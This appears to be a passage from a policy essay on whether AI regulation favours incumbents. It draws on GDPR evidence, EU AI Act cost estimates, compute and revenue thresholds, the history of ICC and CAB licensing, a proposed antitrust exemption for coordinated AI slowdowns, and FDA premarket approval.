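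These estimates are less certain than they look because GDPR affected developers worldwide, which left no good comparison group, so the study mostly compares the market before and after the law. Entry began falling before the law took effect, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers anticipating it. Entry also fell by half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the drop in new apps. But the Apple data cover only new apps, so a clean-up by Google could still account for some of the exits. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one, though the survey couldn't reach developers who had already quit.

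Other researchers mostly agree that small firms suffered more. Johnson reports that in the British industries that attracted the most enforcement, 12% fewer firms entered and 13% more left, relative to other industries. Social media may be an exception. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that GDPR made the social media market less concentrated until 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies, but that the effect then faded.

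The public did get some privacy in return:

- Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, compared online publishers that GDPR covered with others that it didn't, through the end of 2019. Tracking grew in both groups, but it grew less under GDPR, which left each publisher with about four fewer trackers, a reduction of 14.79%. The rebound in vendor use by the end of 2018 therefore doesn't mean that the law had stopped working.
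- Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable US firms because of the law. It made data 22% more expensive for them, but raised their total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%.
- *Before and after GDPR* (2021) is less encouraging. It found no large change in third-party tracking across apps in the UK version of Google's store.

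Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* and concluded that the gains in privacy were modest and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the costs. Whether the gains justified the costs depends on how much people value privacy, and there is little evidence on that. In one survey that Johnson cites, Polish students were willing to pay a total of €6.50 a month for four of the rights in GDPR. Calling GDPR a case of capture would also require evidence that large companies shaped the law to get this result.

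### What the EU's AI Act might cost

There are forecasts of what AI laws will cost firms, but hardly any measurements. The best-known forecast dates from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized business with one high-risk system.

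CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the cost study for the European Commission, objected. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), it explained that Mueller had apparently applied the study's estimate of a 17% increase in costs to all investment in AI. But the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. That correction alone would cut €31 billion to about €3 billion. Even for high-risk systems, the full 17% applies only to companies that don't already do any of what the Act requires, such as checking that their software is accurate.

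The €400,000 is mostly the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. CEPS estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has one avoids most of this cost, and a company that builds one can reuse it for later products.

A few weeks before CEPS published its objections, Mueller argued in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the dispute depends on how many AI systems count as high-risk. Commission staff said they had left quality management out of their estimate because most companies making AI systems already have it. That sounds right for a medical device manufacturer but doubtful for a start-up with ten employees.

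*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still cites both numbers, €400,000 and 17%, as upper estimates, even after the correction. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts initial costs at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of 50 workers whose AI tool counts as high-risk.

CEPS's figures support the worry about small firms, although Mueller exaggerated the total. Setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year would cost between €264,400 and €401,400. That is roughly 3% to 4% of revenue for a company that earns €10 million a year, and less than 0.001% for one that earns €100 billion.

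The EU has responded by easing the rules for smaller companies. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that the trade group's members had found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small firms, and that the Digital Omnibus helps with several of their concerns. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026) explains that the amendment also extends some of the existing relief for small and medium-sized firms to the next size up, "small mid-caps". If Trebbi and colleagues' results carry over to Europe, small mid-caps are the firms that most need this relief.

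Some critics think the Act mainly burdens large companies. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that it costs US technology firms the most because they are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU. She and Mueller could both be right, because they are worried about different parts of the law. The high-risk duties reach many small European businesses, while the chapter on general-purpose models mostly concerns a few large developers, many of them American. Most of the high-risk duties start to apply only in December 2027, so actual figures for their cost are not yet available.

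### What a size threshold changes

California and New York dealt with the problem by exempting small companies from most or all of their rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover only companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations, and impose the heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California includes affiliates' revenue in that total, so a large company can't avoid those duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

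If the full set of duties cost $5 million a year, the smallest company subject to them would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, not 25%. A start-up that stays below 10^26 operations would have none of these duties. It is therefore hard to argue that laws like these crush small competitors.

A threshold also gives incumbents less reason to want the rule, because the rule then raises their costs but not those of their smaller rivals. It can still give one large company an advantage over another. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, had published a safety framework years earlier, so the law required less new work from it than from a large competitor without one. But most of its large competitors also had frameworks, so the advantage was probably small.

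Thresholds also have drawbacks. Trebbi and colleagues cite research, much of it European, which found that exemptions for small firms left too many firms below an efficient size and too few mid-sized firms. That seems a minor risk here, since an AI company with $490 million in revenue would be very unlikely to stop growing to save $5 million. A bigger problem is that a laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet would escape the heaviest duties, no matter how dangerous its models were.

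### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations can apply to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so only a well-funded company could reach the threshold. If the price of computing halved every year, the same training run would cost about $17 million after three years and $4 million after five, when a company with $20 million in revenue might be able to afford it.

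Under the American state laws, such a company would still owe only the lighter duties, because its revenue would be far below $500 million. The EU's AI Act gives it less protection because the Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the prices above, a training run of that size already costs only $14 million.

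California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, developers could have used more of it before reaching $100 million. Small firms would therefore have stayed exempt for longer than under a computing threshold alone, but increasingly powerful models would have been exempt too.

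Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year, so a capability that takes 10^26 operations today might take a quarter or a fifth of that next year. A fixed computing threshold can therefore catch small firms that use a lot of computing while missing more capable models that use less. Ball says this has already happened, since many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run.

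Legislators can update the thresholds, and SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year. Ball thinks even adjustable thresholds are a poor fix, because developers now change their models almost weekly and it may soon be unclear what counts as a single model. He would regulate the company instead, including its smaller models, internal processes and security. The $500 million revenue test partly does this, because it applies to the company rather than the model. Regulating companies would probably exempt small firms for longer, but someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

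### Developers who give their models away

For developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download, the kind of duty can matter more than its cost. Publishing a safety framework costs them about as much as it costs other developers. But monitoring for misuse depends on the model running on the developer's own computers, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run it anywhere. Ball notes that monitoring is often infeasible for open-weight developers, and that they can't guarantee some other safeguards at all, because a malicious user can remove them, often with very little computing power.

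A rule that made such safeguards mandatory would therefore effectively ban open weights above the threshold, even without mentioning them. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain, since free models are substitutes for theirs, and complying would cost them little if they already monitor their users. This closely fits the condition for raising rivals' costs. The rule could also be sensible if the model is so dangerous that nobody should be able to remove its safeguards. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the extra risk, but expected that this could change with later models.

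The state laws are easier on open-weight developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure and incident reports, which these developers can manage. The revenue test may even favour them, because a developer who gives a model away can have millions of users and still earn less than $500 million. This is good for competition, but it means the lightest duties can fall on developers who cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

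## Licences that limit who may compete

A company can usually enter a regulated market by paying the cost of compliance. Licensing is a higher barrier because the government can refuse even a company that is rich, careful and willing to pay. Licensing is the kind of rule that people most often accuse of serving incumbents, and two of Stigler's main examples, trucking and airlines, depended on it.

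### How existing firms get a say

Some licences depend only on the applicant's competence. An American state gives a driving licence to anyone who passes the test, and existing drivers cannot object that there are already enough of them. Other licences also require the applicant to show that the public needs another company. American trucking companies and airlines needed a licence of this kind, called a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", for much of the twentieth century.

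Anyone who wanted to truck other people's goods across state lines for pay had to apply to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Companies already operating on 1 June 1935 could get a certificate by documenting their service. For everyone else, the ICC used a test from a 1936 case about a bus company. The ICC considered whether the new service would meet a public need, whether existing carriers could meet it just as well, and whether the newcomer would harm those carriers in a way that was against the public interest.

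Existing carriers could oppose an application at the hearing by arguing, for example, that their trucks had room to spare or that they were about to start the same service. The ICC generally did not accept a lower price as evidence of need, so an applicant could not win just by offering to charge less.

Objecting could be profitable even when the objector expected to lose. Suppose a newcomer would take $3 million a year in profit from an existing firm, and a $500,000 legal fight would delay it by two years. The existing firm would spend $500,000 to keep $6 million in profit. During the delay, the newcomer pays its own lawyers and earns nothing, so it may give up, or accept a narrower certificate if the objectors agree to withdraw.

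### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The ICC had no power over entry when Congress created it in 1887. Farmers and small-town merchants were angry that railways charged more for some short journeys than for longer ones on the same line, and that they gave secret rebates to big customers such as Standard Oil. States had tried to stop these practices, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate journeys across state lines. The Interstate Commerce Act required rates to be reasonable, made railways publish them, and restricted the rebates and the higher charges for shorter journeys. It also banned pools, in which competing railways shared out traffic or revenue so that none of them gained by cutting prices.

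The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways were the most important advocates of federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. Their pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and no court would enforce the agreements. In Kolko's account, railway managers turned to the government to end price wars they could not end themselves. Amodei wants an AI law for a similar reason, as he thinks only a law can bind every company.

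Other historians dispute this. The 1887 Act banned pooling, which many railways wanted Congress to legalise. Edward Purcell found in 1967 that railways, merchants and other businesses had all lobbied over the Act, and that businessmen were too divided for any one group to have dictated it. The same year, Robert Harbeson defended the older view that the laws were meant to serve the public. Albro Martin went further in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), blaming the ICC for the railways' decline. In 1906 Congress let the ICC set maximum rates, and the ICC then refused increases while costs were rising, which left the railways short of money to invest.

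Kolko's critics have the better case about 1887. The railways fought the new commission in court and won 15 of the 16 rate cases that reached the Supreme Court by 1905. But a weak regulator suited them. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became US Attorney General, advised a railway president not to try to get the commission abolished. He thought it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and he expected it to side with the railways more as it got older.

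Olney's prediction came true more because of Congress than because the ICC grew older. In 1920 Congress told the ICC to set rates that would give the railways a fair return, and let it fix minimum rates and decide who could build new lines. By the 1930s trucks were taking the railways' traffic, and the railways wanted similar controls on trucks. The ICC, state regulators and eventually the larger trucking firms agreed, and Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. Farm groups objected, so Congress exempted trucks that carried unprocessed farm products. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to exempt truckers and railways from antitrust law when they set rates together.

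The farm exemption later made it possible to measure what the licences cost. In the 1950s the courts decided that fresh and frozen poultry counted as farm products, so anyone could carry them without a licence. The Department of Agriculture found that trucking rates fell by 33% for fresh poultry and 36% for frozen. When Congress made certificates easy to get in 1980, the ones trucking firms had bought from each other became almost worthless, and the firms had to write them off.

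The ICC is therefore a better example of an industry getting an existing regulator to restrain its competitors than of an industry creating its own regulator. Even in 1935 the motives were mixed, because many people with no stake in railways believed that cut-throat competition was making the Depression worse.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress gave airlines a similar system in 1938. The agency that soon became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) gave permanent certificates to the 16 "trunk" airlines that already flew the main routes. It decided who could fly each route and at what fare. It could also exempt agreements between airlines from antitrust law by approving them.

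The CAB never admitted another trunk airline, and by 1978 mergers had reduced the original 16 to ten. The board did admit some smaller airlines, often with subsidies, mostly to serve towns that the trunks did not want to serve. A Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy found in 1975 that the CAB had accepted none of the 79 companies that applied to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to fly from coast to coast at low fares. The board did not act on the application for about six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

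The CAB had no power over flights within a single state, so the subcommittee could compare fares on those flights with the fares the CAB regulated. In 1974 Pacific Southwest Airlines charged about $19 to fly the 338 miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco, while the regulated fare from Chicago to Minneapolis, a mile further, was about $39. In Texas, Southwest charged $23 between Dallas and Houston, or $14 in the evenings and at weekends, while a regulated flight of similar length from Los Angeles to Las Vegas cost $29. The regulated airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually heavy traffic. This probably explains part of the gap, but the California airlines also fitted more seats into each plane and filled more of them.

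The higher fares did not make the trunk airlines especially profitable. The CAB controlled prices but not the number of flights, so airlines spent much of the fare money competing for each other's customers with more flights, meals and even lounges with pianos. Many planes flew half empty as a result. A licence can therefore cost the public a great deal without making its holders rich.

The economist Alfred Kahn, who became the CAB's chairman in 1977, began loosening the board's control over airlines before Congress required it. The Airline Deregulation Act followed in October 1978, with support from United, the largest airline, and opposition from most of the other trunk airlines. One of its first effects was to reverse the burden of proof, so that applicants no longer had to show that the public needed a new service, and objectors had to show that it would be against the public interest.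 The CAB lost its power over routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and closed at the end of 1984.

Air fares fell after deregulation in 1978, but they had already been falling as jets made flying cheaper. In *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995), Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tried to separate the effect of deregulation from this earlier trend, and estimated that fares were about 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. But some passengers on short routes from small cities paid more.

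After deregulation, new airlines such as People Express entered quickly, but most of them failed or sold themselves to larger rivals, and the government allowed a wave of mergers in the mid-1980s. By the end of that decade, the national market was at least as concentrated as it had been under the CAB. The typical route still had more competitors than before, because the surviving airlines had moved onto each other's routes. After another round of mergers, four airlines carried about 80% of domestic passengers by 2015. An industry can become concentrated without licences that protect its largest firms, so concentration in AI would not be enough to show that regulation caused it.

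### Licences for AI

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. His company, OpenAI, had released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, two months earlier, so critics suspected the company wanted to stop others from catching up.

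Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) worked the idea out in more detail. It argued that companies would probably not comply reliably with safety standards unless the government got involved. Options included a supervisor that could find and punish violations, and a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. The paper warned about both regulatory capture and overregulation, and admitted that its definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law. Several of its 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is a reason to check who would benefit from the proposal, though many others came from universities and think tanks.

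Congress never adopted licensing, though Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. President Biden's executive order that autumn relied on reporting instead, as later laws in California and New York do. Altman himself told another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful models.

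The idea of requiring government permission returned in 2026, but mostly for models instead of companies. In June, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) described Amodei's call for mandatory testing and predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A milder power under discussion would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). A House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner,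 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

### Is an AI safety licence like an airline route?

Sacks has mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI". In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) points out that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The comparison is also a strange charge of capture, because a DMV may be slow and irritating but does not protect existing drivers from new ones. The CAB is a more worrying example because it did protect existing airlines from new ones.

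An AI safety licence of the kind Altman described would differ from a CAB certificate in several ways. The regulator would ask whether the applicant can build and run a model safely, and would have no reason to ask whether the public needs another AI company. Rivals would not need a right to object. Nobody would set prices or assign territories, and an incumbent that became careless could lose its licence. A safety test can coexist with new competition. Airlines still needed federal safety certification after 1978, and dozens of new ones started.

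The reasons for requiring a licence also differ between airlines and AI. A bad airline mostly harms its own passengers, who can choose another, while a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it. An American AI licence would protect its holders from competition less than an airline route certificate did, because a foreign developer could still release a model for anyone to download.

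But "safe" is almost as vague as "public convenience and necessity", so officials would have a lot of discretion. They would have to learn what safety requires largely from the companies that already build frontier models, and might make those companies' habits the standard. An applicant would also lose money while it waited for a licence. If a law let companies keep selling the models they already had on the market, it would give them the same advantage that existing truckers and airlines got in the 1930s.

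An argument about safety may pose the greatest risk of turning an AI licence into a route certificate. Many people who worry about AI think that competition between developers makes them less careful. An official who believes this could refuse a competent newcomer on the grounds that there are already enough frontier developers, which is very close to the CAB's test. A limit on the pace of development could also exclude newcomers. If the government capped the total computing power for training frontier models and divided it according to last year's use, a newcomer would get none.

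A legislature could prevent licensing from being used to limit competition by telling the regulator to judge applicants only on safety, giving competitors no right to object, and setting a deadline for decisions. People who want fewer developers would dislike such a law, but they would have to argue openly for having fewer.

### Permission to slow down together

In his September essay, Amodei also asked for a narrow exemption from US antitrust law so that rival companies can discuss safety and coordinate a slower pace. Governments would only need to permit the discussions, not join them, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

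A joint pause by AI companies could break US law, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. Even if the court did weigh benefits and harms, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

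The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but the companies have little reason to trust that the others will stop. If they sign a contract with inspections and penalties for cheating, the pause is more likely to hold, but the contract gives a plaintiff the evidence it would need. A company that loses in court can owe three times the damage it caused. A lawsuit in September already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement to slow AI (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

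An example can explain why companies say they cannot slow down alone and why critics distrust them. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. A company that stopped alone for a year would save $10 billion but lose customers worth $15 billion, so neither stops alone. If both stopped, each would save $10 billion and lose no customers. A safety pause and a cartel look the same in this example, and the difference is whether the public gains enough safety to make up for getting better models a year later.

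Critics mostly see the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as an attempt to form a cartel. In a Patriot Post column, Erickson told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", and the Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for an exemption and a host of regulations at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

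Ferguson is right to worry about combining an agreement to slow down with licensing. The agreement alone would bring large developers little commercial benefit if a newcomer could carry on and take their customers, just as cheating broke up the railway pools. A licence that kept newcomers out would solve that problem. Truckers had both advantages from 1948, when Congress let them set rates together while the ICC limited entry.

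Airline regulation is an even closer precedent. In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) let American, TWA and United agree to fly fewer planes on several long routes, because half-empty flights were costing them money. During the 1973 oil crisis the airlines could also say, correctly, that such agreements saved fuel. The Justice Department objected to the agreements, and the CAB ended them in 1975.

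### What the exemption bill would allow

In July 2026, before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would grant an exemption of this kind. A companion bill in the House has co-sponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

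The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes sharing information and coordinating defences, and quotes supporters from Google to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but does not mention delaying new models. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers both information sharing and agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The risks that could justify an agreement include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improving AI that makes the other dangers more likely.

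The bill has serious limits. Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. That is a demanding test, and a cautious company lawyer might still advise against a pause.

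Other parts are looser than the sponsors suggest:

- The announcement promises an explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the bill, that ban applies only to the clause on exchanging information, not to the clause on delays. A price-fixing deal would still be illegal, because the delay clause does not cover prices, but a boycott is less clear. The clause covers limits on the use of "artificial intelligence" in general, so large companies might claim protection for an agreement not to host a smaller rival's model.
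- The companies need to notify the Justice Department but not to get its approval. If they prove that their purpose was security, the Attorney General can get a court to stop them only by showing that the agreement would probably increase security risks overall. Harm to competition would not be enough.
- The notices would be secret, so customers and smaller developers might not know that an agreement existed. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay and no date on which the exemption expires.

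Congress could fix most of these problems without giving up the idea. It could extend the ban on boycotts to cover delays, publish a summary of each notice, and make each agreement lapse unless the companies justified it again.

It is less clear that the companies need an exemption. The law firm partner Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. One expert opposed going further because industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. A defence of the bill published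 by Just Security argues that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation and that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information is a good precedent. The 2015 law does seem a good precedent for warnings about stolen models, but it is a weaker one for joint delays, which restrict what customers can buy.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so they would not need an antitrust exemption. A law would also answer part of the cartel objection, because Congress, not the companies, would choose the thresholds, and smaller developers and customers could contest them before they took effect.

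## Government approval before a product is released

If Congress told developers to stop at certain thresholds, someone would still have to decide whether a particular model had crossed one. Under premarket approval, a regulator makes that decision before release by judging the developer's evidence.

In the United States, a company developing a new medicine starts with laboratory and animal studies, then needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the drug on people. After several rounds of trials, often with thousands of patients, the company applies to sell the drug, and FDA experts take 6 to 10 months to decide. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes the same approach for AI, describes a similar process for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration and the manufacturer design the ground and flight tests together, so the regulator helps decide what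 counts as evidence before it reviews the results.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can hurt the public by approving a harmful product or by holding back a useful one, but agencies mostly get blamed for approving harmful products. People can usually identify the victims of a bad drug, while a patient who dies waiting for a good one may never have heard of it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing about its failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count, as Seidman reported in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). Henry Miller, a former FDA official, wrote in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) that approving a harmful product can be "a career killer", while delaying a good one is "usually a nonevent".

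Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives over the next year and a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people. Releasing it now would save a net 700 lives on average. But if officials get the full blame for every death the drug causes, and only a twentieth as much for every death a delay causes, they can expect 200 deaths' worth of blame for releasing the drug and 45 for waiting a year, so they will wait.

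More generally, let p be the chance that the product is harmful, H the deaths it would then cause, and B the lives it would save if it is safe. The public is better off with immediate release if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

If s is the share of blame that officials get for a death from delay, they will release the product only if

s × (1 − p) × B > p × H

Whenever s is less than 1, the agency will be stricter than the public should want, even if no company has ever tried to influence it. Someone who sees only that the agency keeps new products out could easily mistake this strictness for entry-barrier capture.

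The imbalance can change. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, which made the harm from delay much more difficult to ignore.

### American medicines after 1962

The FDA got its power over new drugs after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked.

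Congress tightened the law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in other countries. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the American application because she thought the testing was inadequate. Doctors had still given the drug to about 20,000 Americans as an experiment, which the old law allowed with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The 1962 amendments required consent from test subjects and proof of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. They also gave the FDA 180 days to review an application and required its approval before sale, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not objected.

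The new rules might not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who think the drug would have passed them. But the rules did make applications longer. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The FDA approved an average of 50 innovative drugs a year from 1955 to 1960, but only 17 a year from 1965 to 1970 (Gieringer 1985, *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*). In 1973, Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments left consumers $250 million to $350 million a year worse off. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug would have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Demand had hardly fallen even before 1962, so he estimated that keeping ineffective drugs off the market was worth only about $100 million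 a year to consumers. Against that, he estimated that they lost $300 million to $400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

Critics attacked both sides of this calculation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in an economics journal, and senators questioned Peltzman about it with some hostility. These are the main objections:

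- The decline in new drugs began before the amendments took effect, and a similar decline happened abroad. Peltzman had tried to allow for this by predicting how many drugs companies would have introduced as demand grew, but Gieringer still thought that he blamed too much of the decline on regulation. Companies may have become more careful by themselves after thalidomide.
- The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly stable, so the country had mostly lost minor ones. Peltzman replied that the FDA's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant drop.
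- Sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works, since people have spent fortunes on worthless remedies. When expert panels reviewed the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, they found only 12% effective for all their claims, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. That suggests more waste than Peltzman found, though a drug that failed one claim could still be good for something else.

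Other evidence supports Peltzman's conclusion that approval had become too slow, but not necessarily his dollar figures. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He found that Britain got useful drugs earlier, with little added harm from side effects. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, apparently because one very sceptical official could block them. In 1973 the agency told senators that Americans were not missing any valuable drug, but the head of its drug bureau took that back a year later.

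The FDA then sped up its approvals, which carried its own risks. In 1982 the maker of Oraflex, an arthritis drug with "fast track" approval, had to withdraw it after it proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients.

### Why older firms may get faster approval without capture

Large, established drug companies tend to get quicker decisions from the FDA. They also seem to have coped better with the 1962 amendments, which reduced innovation more at small firms. Anyone who followed Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from its effects would suspect capture.

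In another explanation, Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA acts mainly to preserve its reputation for protecting patients. That reputation brings it public support, legal powers and talented staff, and protects it from political attack. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the reputation, and withdrawing the drug later would not fully repair it. The agency therefore keeps studying a drug to learn more, even after the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. It stops when the pressure from patients and the company outweighs the value of what it could still learn.

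Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, turns this into a mathematical model. The harm that the agency has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger, σ measures how noisy the evidence is, and z(t) is random noise with variance t. The agency wants to know μ but sees only X. It starts with an estimate of μ, which is more precise for a company whose products it already knows.

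In a simplified version of the model, the agency approves an acceptable drug once its uncertainty about μ, measured as a variance, falls to 0.25. If it starts with a variance of V and σ is 1, its variance after t years of review is 1 / (1/V + t). The review then takes three years for an unfamiliar company with V = 1 and two years for a familiar one with V = 0.5. The agency approves the familiar company's drug a year earlier even if both drugs are equally safe and nobody at the agency prefers either company. In Carpenter's full model, familiarity can help even a company with a worse safety record than average, because the agency has less left to learn about it.

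Carpenter finds a similar advantage for the first drug that treats a disease. Organised patients press harder for a first treatment than for a fifth, so later drugs wait longer for approval, even if they are better. Large companies may enter these markets earlier, and they can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* shows that the first companies in a market can get favourable treatment either because they have captured the regulator or because the regulator is trying to satisfy patients. Faster approval for incumbents is therefore weak evidence of capture without evidence of what they did to get it. Miller, who reviewed Carpenter's later book on the FDA, doubts that reputation explains as much of the agency's behaviour as Carpenter claims. In Miller's experience, officials also wanted bigger budgets and more responsibilities, which would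 make an agency expand its rules whether or not they helped patients or companies.

But the reason for a delay makes little difference to a new entrant. If an AI agency reviewed models in the same way, companies that had worked with government testers for years would probably get faster answers than companies the agency didn't know.

### Medical devices

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new type of high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. The delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. The technology's novelty explained little of the difference, but approval became much faster once the FDA published clear guidelines on what it required. The first company seems to wait while the FDA works out its own requirements,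 and its competitors benefit from that work. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to go first, probably because they could less easily afford the wait.

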